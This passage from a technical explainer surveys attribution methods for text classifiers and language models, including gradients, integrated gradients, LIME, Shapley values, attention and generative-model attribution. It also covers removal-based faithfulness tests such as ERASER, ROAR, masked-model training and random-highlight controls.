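These match the scores from leaving one word out, because the rule is linear in each word when the other is held fixed. Neural networks usually aren't linear in this way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, but setting the input to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. The same can happen with a classifier that already gives its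 answer a probability close to 1.

Gradients are fast to compute, since one backward pass gives them for all the words at once. But a language model represents each word by a list of numbers, so each word's gradient is a list of slopes that must be condensed into one score. If a word has the slopes 3 and −3, their average is 0, but the sum of their absolute values is 6. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured how much the choice of method matters by planting an artificial word in the training data, so that they knew what their classifiers relied on. For a film-review classifier built on BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, absolute values put the planted word first in 99 percent of the test texts, compared with 41 percent for plain averages.

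Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, used the absolute values of gradients and found a case where they were misleading. Their simplest network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients highlighted only the second half. That half scored as positive on its own, so the network must have relied on "I hate the movie".

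A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input:

score of word i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For text, this means multiplying each number in the word's list by its slope and adding up the products, as in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014). The result estimates how much the score would change if every number in the list shrank to zero while the slopes stayed the same. In "not good" both inputs are 1, so multiplying by them leaves the scores at −1 and −2.

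In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use two investments to explain why the gradient is multiplied by the input. One investment returns 1.05 times the money put in, and the other returns 10 times. These returns are the gradients, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, they end up with $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. The gradient alone helps in deciding what to change, while multiplying it by the input shows how much each investment contributed to the total.

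The gradient can also be taken of either the probability or the logit, the raw score from which the classifier calculates the probability. With two classes, this choice doesn't affect the ranking of the words, because the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p), which is the same for every word.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with the flat regions. The method starts from a baseline input x′, such as an empty text, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. It averages the slopes along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

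score of word i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the route covered so far. On the way from the empty text to "not good", both words have the value α, so the calculation is:

- good: the slope is 1 − 2α, which falls from 1 to −1. Its average is 0, so the score is 0.
- not: the slope is −2α, which falls from 0 to −2. Its average is −1, so the score is −1.

The two scores add up to −1, which is the difference between f(not good) and f(empty). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that the method has it for ordinary networks. It is also a check on the calculation, because a computer samples the slopes at only a limited number of points. With four steps, at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the scores are −0.25 and −1.25. They add up to −1.5 instead of −1, so four steps are too few. With 40 steps the total is −1.05. Sundararajan and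 colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to get within 5 percent, and up to 1,000 for a translation model.

Changing the baseline changes the scores, even for this rule. If the baseline is "good" instead of the empty text, "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −2. If the baseline is "not", "good" gets −1 and "not" gets 0. Each pair of scores correctly adds up to the difference in output from its own baseline.

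For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. They admit that a row of zeros isn't a valid text. Bastings and colleagues compared baselines on BERT. In short film reviews, integrated gradients ranked the planted word first 29 percent of the time with zeros and 71 percent with the placeholder that BERT's original training used for hidden words. The placeholder used to fill up short texts did best, at 79 percent, but its rate was only 28 percent in longer reviews.

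The choice between logit and probability matters here too. In the short reviews, switching from logits to probabilities reduced the 71 percent to 48 percent. The factor p(1 − p) changes along the route and gives the most weight to the stretch where the classifier is least certain, where different words may matter.

Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT both pass the score back through the network in a single sweep. DeepLIFT replaces the slope at each nonlinear step with the average slope between the baseline and the input. Ancona and colleagues found that its results are usually close to those of integrated gradients, but that it fails in networks that multiply signals together. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both methods can give different scores for two networks with identical outputs. This objection depends on the model assumption that Lyu and colleagues reject.

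### LIME

Researchers call the linear formula that LIME fits near one input a surrogate model. Ribeiro and colleagues compute it for text in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weights fall.
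4. Fit a linear model g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. The fit makes the weighted squared error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, using no more than K words.

The numbers b₁, b₂ and so on are the attribution scores. For "not good" we can use all four possible texts and give them equal weights. Since every combination then occurs exactly once, the best value for a word is the average score of the texts that contain it minus the average score of the texts that don't:

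- good: (1 + (−1))/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0
- not: (0 + (−1))/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = −1

The complete surrogate, 0.5 − not, is off by 0.5 on all four texts, and it predicts −0.5 for "not good" itself. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly nonlinear near the input. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the copies and telling the user, which would be a useful warning here.

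The weights can change the scores substantially. If the original text has a weight of 1, the one-word texts 0.5 each and the empty text 0.1, then "good" gets −0.6 and "not" gets −1.6. If we ignore the empty text, the surrogate fits the other three texts perfectly and the scores become −1 and −2, the same as from leaving one word out. So the scores depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance, and few readers of a highlight will see that setting.

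LIME also treats the text as a collection of words without order, so removing "not" removes every "not" in the comment. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different scores, especially with few copies. When Bastings and colleagues tested LIME on a toxicity classifier, it ranked the planted word at the top for 67 percent of texts with 100 copies and for 98 percent with 1,000.

### Shapley values and SHAP

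Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. For a text, the words are the team and the score is what they earn. We add the words one at a time and record how much the score changes when each one arrives. The order can matter, so we repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

| Order | Change from "good" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
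| good, then not | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| not, then good | −1 − 0 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 0 | −1 |

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set of words S comes before word i. With n words in the text, it is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only those words are present. Even a short comment has too many of these scores to compute, so programs usually compute only a sample.

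Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP methods on this formula. They consider all explanations that give each word a number and add the numbers up, and show that only Shapley values satisfy three requirements:

- The numbers, plus a fixed starting value, add up to the model's score.
- Absent features get nothing.
- If a word's contribution in a changed model is at least as large as before, whatever other words are present, its number doesn't fall.

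LIME's usual weights don't guarantee this, but a version called Kernel SHAP uses weights that do. It weights a copy with |z| remaining words by (n − 1)/[C(n, |z|) × |z| × (n − |z|)], where C(n, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| words out of n. This weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. Equal weights give the same scores when there are two words, but generally not when there are more. If a rule scores 1 only when three particular words are all present, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3, but a LIME fit with equal weights gives each of them 1/4.

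The proof establishes how to divide the score once v(S) is known, but v(S) depends on how we fill in the missing words. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the words in S, although their practical methods usually simplify the calculation by treating the words as independent. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional expectation agrees with the rules of probability.

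That version can give credit to a word that the model ignores. Take the classifier that rejects every comment containing "mayor", and suppose that 10 percent of all comments mention the mayor, but half of those containing "idiot" do. If we consider only these two words in a comment that has both, learning that "idiot" is present raises the expected score from 0.1 to 0.5 if we don't yet know about "mayor", and changes nothing if we do. The Shapley value of "idiot" is the average of these two effects, 0.2, and "mayor" gets 0.7. If we treat the words as independent, "idiot" gets 0 and "mayor" gets 0.9. Only the second pair is faithful to what the classifier uses. The first pair measures how much each word helps predict the decision, which depends partly on which words occur together in other people's comments.

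Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on "not good", but they don't always agree. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole route from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed this example and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

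### Why "good" can score both −1 and 0

The results for "not good" fall into two groups:

| Method | good | not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one word out | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Gradient, and gradient times input | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients from the empty text | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| LIME with equal weights | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If we want to know how each word changes the score while the other word stays in place, the correct answer for "good" is −1, because adding it to "not" lowers the score from 0 to −1. If we instead want to divide the difference in score between "not good" and an empty text among the words, their shares must add up to −1. The scores from leaving one word out don't work as shares because they add up to −3. Averaging the effect of "good" without "not" (1) and with it (−1) gives "good" a share of 0.

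No pair of scores can predict both the effect of removing each word alone and the effect of removing the two together. The first requires scores of −1 and −2, which add up to −3, but the second requires scores that add up to −1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared, including integrated gradients and leaving one word out, produce scores that correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

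One solution is to score pairs of words as well. Multiplying out the rule gives good − 2 × good × not, so the scores are 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for the pair. Sun describes explanations that show such interactions. They would mark the link between "not" and "good", which highlighting single words can't do. But scoring every pair in a 20-word comment would take 190 scores for the pairs alone, and could still miss effects that involve three words.

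### Attention weights

RoBERTa and most other current language models contain attention weights, which look like ready-made attribution scores. A layer uses them to update the numbers for one word with information from the others. It computes a query vector q for the word it is updating, and a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for each word it draws on. The weights are:

λᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ/√d)

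Here d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

An attention weight is therefore a word's share in one average at one point in the network. It is never negative, so it can't show that a word counted against the decision. A large weight on a value vector of zeros adds nothing to the average. A model has many layers, and each usually computes several sets of weights in parallel, so someone has to choose among the sets or combine them. In the later layers, the vector at the position of "good" may already contain information from "not". Researchers still dispute whether attention weights explain decisions at all.

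In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) multiply each word's value vector by its attention weight and by the gradient of the output, add up the products and set negative totals to zero. They also replace softmax with a gentler scaling so that a few words don't take nearly all the weight. Using the gradient brings in each word's effect on the output, but the highlight still leaves out words that counted against the output, because their negative totals are set to zero.

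### When the model writes text

A classifier produces one score, but a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text and starts again. For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

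Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so scores are commonly computed separately for each output token. The analysis tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), for example, uses gradients, integrated gradients or removal to fill a grid showing how much each input token influenced each output token. Another language model then describes the grid in words, which may introduce errors.

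Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that such scores have no fixed meaning until someone states which output they explain and which tokens can receive credit. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". We can explain the last word in several ways:

- **Any earlier token can receive credit.** Most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely.
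- **Only the prompt can receive credit, and the French words before "noir" stay fixed.** Now "black" gets most of it.
- **The scores explain the whole French sentence.** Only the prompt can receive credit, and the method adds up the log-probabilities of all the output tokens.

If we keep the earlier French words fixed, we miss any influence the prompt had through them. "Noir" is masculine because "chien" is, and "chien" is there because the prompt contains "dog". With "chien" fixed, "dog" may get no credit for the ending of "noir".

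Nguyen measured the difference by applying integrated gradients to a language model's short answers to 120 factual questions. When all earlier tokens were eligible, the model's own words received 29 percent of the total attribution, the question 25 percent, the operator's general instructions 10 percent, and formatting tokens that carry no content 36 percent. When only the prompt was eligible, the ranking of its tokens changed considerably, and on average just over half of the original top five stayed in the top five.

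This can mislead a developer who wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact. If the highlights fall on the preceding words of the summary, the developer may conclude that the source document had nothing to do with the error. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The highlights correctly show which tokens made the next one likely, but something in the source may still have caused the error. Older models show the same effect. In 2015, Li and colleagues trained a network to repeat sentences and found that the gradients for "boring" were larger for words the network had just generated than for "boring" in the original.

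Choosing the output score takes more care than with a two-class classifier. The logit of "noir" is a score for that token alone, while its probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. A word that makes all adjectives more likely can raise the logit of "noir" without making "noir" more likely relative to "blanc". In Nguyen's experiment, the rankings based on the logit, the probability and the log probability had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another, where 1 means the same order.

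Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, object that most existing methods rely on linear approximations, which miss much of what happens when a model generates text. Their method adds second-order effects, meaning changes in the slopes. Based on the slopes of −1 and −2 in "not good", removing both words would raise the score by 3, from −1 to 2. The second-order term of −2 corrects the prediction to 0, the true score of the empty text. The method also measures how the output probabilities change when it masks a token, and traces influence from layer to layer. Pramanik and Bastian report that it beats earlier methods on faithfulness and on agreement with human annotations, though such agreement is evidence only of plausibility.

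Finding a baseline for integrated gradients is also harder in models that write from left to right. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, these models never learn an input that means "no information here", so zeros and padding are unlike the inputs they were trained on. Diffusion language models, which start with hidden tokens and fill them in gradually, do learn such a placeholder, which integrated gradients can use as the baseline.

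Completeness can fail as well. Nguyen's model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. As the input moves away from the baseline, the model switches abruptly between sub-networks, and its output jumps in ways the slopes don't capture. After 200 steps, the sum of the scores typically differed by 47 percent from the change it should have equaled. Holding the choice of sub-networks constant reduced the gap to 17 percent. On a diffusion model, the gap was still 13 percent after 2,048 steps. The scores from the mixture of experts were still somewhat informative, since removing tokens in order of their scores had more effect than removing them in random order for 91 percent of the output tokens tested.

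## Testing by removing the highlighted words

Attribution methods can highlight different words in the same text, so anyone who relies on a highlight needs a way to check it. The most common check is to take the highlighted words out and see how far the model's score falls:

1. Choose how many words to highlight, and take the k words with the highest attribution scores.
2. Run the model on the full text and note its score for the label it chose.
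3. Run it again without those k words, or with only those k words.
4. Record the change in the score for the same label.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the standard definitions. If r stands for the highlighted words in the text x, then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its score substantially. Confusingly, it should have low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone should keep the score close to the original. In the earlier comment with two insults, highlighting "idiot" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02, which is bad, and a sufficiency of 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01, which is very good.

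Both numbers depend on k. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average number of words that people had marked in texts of the same kind. They also proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a single cutoff, which they call the area over the perturbation curve. It removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words in turn and averages the falls in score:

(1/6) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top words up to step k)], for k = 0 to 5

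At step 0 no words have been removed, so that term is zero. In a review of 200 words, the other steps remove 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 words. If the score falls by 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, the sum is 0.90 and the average over all six steps is 0.15. The average doesn't show where the fall happened. Falls of 0, 0, 0, 0.10 and 0.80 also give 0.15, even though removing the 20 highest-ranked words made no difference to the score.

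### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against sources and reading reports of clinical trials. Before ERASER, researchers tested their methods on different data with different measures, so the results were hard to compare. The benchmark gave them common data, separate measures for plausibility and faithfulness, and a first set of results.

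The table gives the averages over the five cutoffs for two of the tasks. In the sentence-pair task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last row comes from ten random orderings of the words.

| Highlight | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
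| Attention | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

LIME did best in every column. On the film reviews, attention weights agreed with the human marks better than LIME did, but the model's score depended less on the words picked by attention than on those picked by LIME. On the sentence pairs, keeping the words with the highest attention weights preserved the score less well than keeping random words.

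LIME has an advantage in this test because, like the test, it runs the model on copies of the text with words missing, and it computes its scores from the results. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, repeat an objection from earlier work that such tests mostly measure how similar an explanation method is to the test. That seems too strong if "faithful" just means that the model's output depends on the highlighted words, since finding such words is then what LIME should be good at. The objection is fair if the highlight is supposed to describe how the model handles ordinary, complete texts.

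DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and offered their measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as a starting point, but researchers have made them the default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still presents the two measures as the codified form of the removal test.

### One film review, two results

In an example from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for the label "positive". An explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words left, the score is 0.72.

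The sufficiency is 0.06, which sounds small, but the model gives "positive" a score of 0.50 even when the text is empty. The review therefore added only 0.28, and Basu and Chakraborty calculate how much of that remains:

share kept = [f(r) − f(empty)] / [f(x) − f(empty)] = (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79%

They then repeat the test, but replace the other words instead of deleting them. The input is now "gorgeous a seductive an", and the model gives "positive" a score of 0.61. The share kept is (0.61 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 39 percent. The model, the review and the highlight are the same in both calculations.

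Dividing by the difference between the full text's score and the empty text's score makes results easier to compare across texts, but the ratio is unstable when that difference is small. If the full review had scored 0.52 and the empty text 0.50, a score of 0.54 for the highlighted words would mean they kept 200 percent of the signal.

### Texts with holes

The main flaw in the removal test is that the model learned from complete sentences, not fragments like "gorgeous seductive". Its score for such a fragment may fall because the words it relied on are gone, or only because it handles damaged text badly. Conversely, if a toxicity classifier happens to give garbled text a high score, removing the words it relied on may hardly lower the score, and a faithful highlight will look unfaithful.

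Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in image recognition. Their network correctly identified 77 percent of the pictures in a standard collection, but only 0.5 percent when they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant color. New networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage identified 64 percent. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on pictures like these.

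They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, so the removal test made a completely wrong ranking look informative.

### Retraining after the removal

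Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called "remove and retrain" (ROAR). It removes the supposedly most important features from every training and test example, then trains a new model and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on altered examples, the altered test examples resemble its training data. If accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, the highlighted features carried useful information. On the artificial data, ROAR correctly showed no loss of accuracy until it began removing the four informative features.

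On real pictures, the standard methods of gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random choice, and often did worse. Two other methods did far better than random. Both compute gradients for many noisy copies of the picture, then one averages the squares of these gradients and the other takes their variance. Averaging the gradients without squaring them didn't help. These results don't show that integrated gradients would fail on text, because neighboring pixels in a picture carry much of the same information.

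ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets. ROAR also tests a retrained model instead of the one whose decisions needed explaining. If we remove "mayor" from all the comments and retrain the toy classifier that relied on it, the new classifier will learn to recognize insults and may be just as accurate as the old one. The highlight on "mayor" then scores poorly even though it was faithful, because the insults in the data also predict the answer.

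Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to fix this problem. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a method ranks "great" first and "movie" second, ROAR masks both words, but a new model can still see from "liked" that the review is positive. Their recursive version masks "great", retrains the model and computes new attribution scores. If the new model relies on "liked", a faithful method will rank that word first, and the next round will mask it.

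The score is based on two curves that plot accuracy, or a similar measure of performance, against the share of words masked. One curve is for masking the highlighted words and the other is for masking random words. The score is the area between the curves, divided by what that area would be if the first step of masking highlighted words already reduced performance to its level on fully masked text. A score of 0 percent means that the highlight is no better than random, and 100 percent means that masking the first few highlighted words hurt performance as much as masking the whole text.

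On eight datasets, no method was consistently best. On the sentence-pair task, integrated gradients scored −14 percent with an older type of network and 57 percent with RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored higher than plain gradients on long film reviews (35 percent against 25 percent) but lower on a set of artificial story puzzles (42 percent against 58 percent). They took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients. In the older network, attention weights were among the best methods on most datasets, contrary to several earlier studies. A company can't tell from these figures which method suits its own classifier, and Madsen and colleagues make no general recommendation.

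Recursive ROAR can leak the correct label because it computes attribution scores for that label. It masks "bad" in negative reviews, where the word supports the label, but leaves it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that any review in which "bad" is still visible must be positive. Such leaks can raise the accuracy after masking, which makes an attribution method look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that leaks can't make it look more faithful. The test still can't establish how faithful an explanation is to one particular model, since it trains new models at every step. Madsen and colleagues accept this and describe it as a test of a type of model on a task.

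### Training the model to read masked text

Another remedy is to train the model to handle missing words before anyone uses it. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) do this in the last stage of RoBERTa's training. They leave half of the examples in each batch complete. In each of the others, they replace a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, with the placeholder. Researchers can then run the removal test on the same model that makes the decisions, without retraining it.

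They tested this on 16 datasets. The new models did as well as ordinary ones on complete texts, though they needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data. On fully masked texts, the ordinary models did worse than a program that always guesses the most common label, a clear sign that the placeholders distorted their predictions. The new models did about as well as that program, as they should when every word is hidden. In a statistical test on the models' internal numbers, partly masked texts consistently resembled the training data only for the new models, though failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

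With the same scale as before, these were some of the results on short film reviews:

| Method | Ignoring signs | Keeping signs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving one word out | 55% | 171% |
| Integrated gradients | 45% | 106% |
| Gradient times input | 24% | −12% |

A method that keeps the sign of each word's score can distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it. It can then mask all the supporting words first and leave the opposing ones, so the model switches to the wrong label. This pushes the model's accuracy below what it gets on an empty text, which is why some results exceed 100 percent.

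A search procedure that looks for the most damaging order in which to mask the words scored even higher, at 187 percent. It optimizes the test result directly, so its score isn't independent evidence that the test measures the right thing. Leaving one word out has the same advantage to a lesser degree. Madsen and colleagues expected methods that use masking to do well here, since these models can handle masked text. They couldn't measure how much their training had improved the highlights, because the comparison would have required testing ordinary models on masked text, which those models can't handle.

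The main drawback is that someone has to choose this training in advance. A moderation site could do so and then test the classifier it actually uses. An auditor who receives a finished classifier can't, unless allowed to train it further, which would produce a different model. The procedure is also designed for models like RoBERTa, whose original training includes a placeholder, while the training of most chatbots does not.

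F-Fidelity, a method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, also fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing the explanation. According to Basu and Chakraborty, this fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset, and the method tests whether the explanation would be faithful if the model understood texts with missing words. An auditor, however, needs to know whether the explanation is faithful to the model in use.

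### Replacing words instead of deleting them

If deleting words produces strange texts, one could replace them with other words instead. Basu and Chakraborty take substitutes from other examples in the same dataset and exclude words that would give away the label. This keeps the text the same length and requires no training.

The resulting text, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", is still unnatural, and there is no more reason to expect a model trained on film reviews to handle it sensibly than "gorgeous seductive". Substitutes can also add signals of their own. When the task was to identify the topic of news articles, Basu and Chakraborty found that their list of excluded words didn't cover the topic words. They estimate that such words are rare among the substitutes, and 3.7 percent of the 490 examples they checked contained a suspicious word. The win rate, their measure of how well a highlight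 does, differed by 3 percentage points between these examples and the rest, which could be chance.

Placeholders can be much worse. Basu and Chakraborty tried them on GPT-2, an early text-writing model that was not trained to interpret placeholders. The results were so poor that they excluded placeholders from their main experiments on such models. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that the ranking of attribution methods in removal tests depends heavily on what replaces the missing features. A developer who compares methods using only one kind of replacement may therefore choose a method that would rank lower with another.

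### Comparing with random highlights

*Behind the [MASK]* (2026) tests a dementia-detection model by masking the words that supposedly support the diagnosis, on the reasoning that the predicted probability of dementia should fall if the highlight is faithful. But any removal damages a text, so the probability might also fall if we masked the same number of words at random. Without that comparison, a fall proves little.

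As a control, Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random sets with as many words as the highlight and calculate the share of the signal that each set keeps. The highlight's win rate is the percentage of random sets that it beats by keeping more of the signal. In the film-review example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 46 of the 50 sets when the other words are deleted, a win rate of 92 percent. The win rate is 68 percent when the other words are replaced instead.

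A win rate of 92 percent for a single text is weaker evidence than it sounds, and averages over many texts are more informative. Four of the 50 random sets did at least as well as the highlight, so by Basu and Chakraborty's formula the p-value is (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.1. A random highlight would do this well about one time in ten. The comparison is also coarse for very short texts. Five words form only ten pairs, so if the highlight is two words, about five of the 50 random draws will be the highlight itself, and the formula counts these ties as losses.

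The test covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: short film reviews, long film reviews, sentence pairs and news topics. Each task had 500 examples. Attention weights and gradients were each used to highlight the top 20 percent of the words, which makes 56 combinations of model, task and method.

With deletion, the highlights did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In some short reviews, the gradients picked out "a" at the start and ignored words like "gorgeous". But nine of the 18 had win rates between 45 and 50 percent. Basu and Chakraborty give margins of error for only five results, ranging from about 2 to 5.5 points, so several of the nine could easily be due to chance. The clearest failure was GPT-2 on sentence pairs, where gradients won only 29.5 percent of the time. Random words would have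 explained that model's decisions better, at least if a highlight is supposed to contain enough to reproduce the score. These experiments didn't measure comprehensiveness, so they don't show whether the score depended on the highlighted words.

The largest gap between deletion and replacement was 44 percentage points, for the attention highlights of a small Llama model judging sentence pairs. These highlights won 86.4 percent of the time with deletion but only 42.6 percent with replacement, which is worse than random. The gradient highlights for the same model and task won about 83 percent of the time with both methods.

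Gaps of that size were unusual. For attention, the two results were within 10 points of each other in 24 of the 28 pairs. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55 percent as positive evidence, and changing how words were removed moved the result across that threshold in 5 of the 28 pairs. Deletion usually gave slightly higher figures on short texts, while replacement did so for most models on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80 percent of a long review leaves little that resembles a review.

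Results also varied with language and with the wording of the instructions. In French, attention highlights won 16 percent of the time for GPT-2 and 81 percent for a larger Llama model. On short English reviews, a shorter instruction reduced GPT-2's figure from 73 to 43 percent. A result may therefore not hold for the same model after a developer rewrites the instruction.

Basu and Chakraborty also measured whether a highlight's win rate correlated with its overlap with human highlights. They tested three of the models on the sentence-pair task, for which people had marked the relevant words. The correlation was below 0.04 in every case. With about 400 examples per model, they would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, but could have missed a smaller one. This result supports the view that plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests, though only for one task.

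They recommend testing with at least two ways of removing words and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. They support this with four reviews where the right verdict is supposedly known. In these reviews, gradients highlighted a word like "a", and both versions gave a win rate of zero. That highlight is implausible, but it could still be faithful, since the model might have relied on "a" just as the toy classifier relied on "mayor". Researchers can know the right verdict only if they plant the model's reason themselves.

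Using random deletions as a control accounts only for the number of words removed. Deleting four nouns can damage a sentence more than deleting four articles, even if the model doesn't rely on those nouns for its decision. A stricter control would delete random words of the same kinds as the highlighted ones and in similar positions.

DeYoung and colleagues had already reported results for random orderings, although Basu and Chakraborty describe random comparisons as missing from earlier frameworks. Basu and Chakraborty's addition is to calculate a win rate for each highlight and test it statistically. Using a win rate can greatly change the results. In a further experiment, they tested chatbots' written reasoning by removing whole steps instead of single words. They counted a raw comprehensiveness above 0.5 as a pass on the older measure and a win rate above 55 percent as a pass on theirs.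 The results for comprehensiveness differed in 53 cases, 49 of which passed only on the older measure. In one case the comprehensiveness was 0.95, but removing random steps had an even larger effect in most trials. The number of disagreements depends partly on the 0.5 threshold, which Basu and Chakraborty chose themselves.

### Soft removal in models that write text

The tests described so far need a cutoff to decide whether to keep or remove each word. Soft removal instead uses the word's attribution score as a probability. If a word has a score of 0.8, the test for sufficiency keeps it with a probability of 80 percent and otherwise replaces the numbers that represent it with zeros. The test for comprehensiveness removes it with a probability of 80 percent. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) chose soft removal for *EvalxNLP*, their toolkit for comparing explanation methods, because they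 consider complete removal inaccurate.

For a model that writes text, the tester has to compare its probabilities for all possible next tokens. Huang and Chan use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common:

H(p, p′) = (1/√2) × √Σ(√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)²

Let D₀ be the distance between the model's original probabilities and those it gives when every input word is zero. The two measures are then:

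soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_kept) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D_removed / D₀

D_kept and D_removed are the distances after the test keeps or removes words, respectively, according to their scores. Higher is better for both, unlike sufficiency in ERASER, for which lower is better.

Huang and Chan point out that these measures reward a method simply for giving high scores. For example, a useless method that gives every word a score of 1 gets a perfect 1 on both tests. The sufficiency test keeps the whole text, so nothing changes, and the comprehensiveness test removes the whole text, so D_removed equals D₀.

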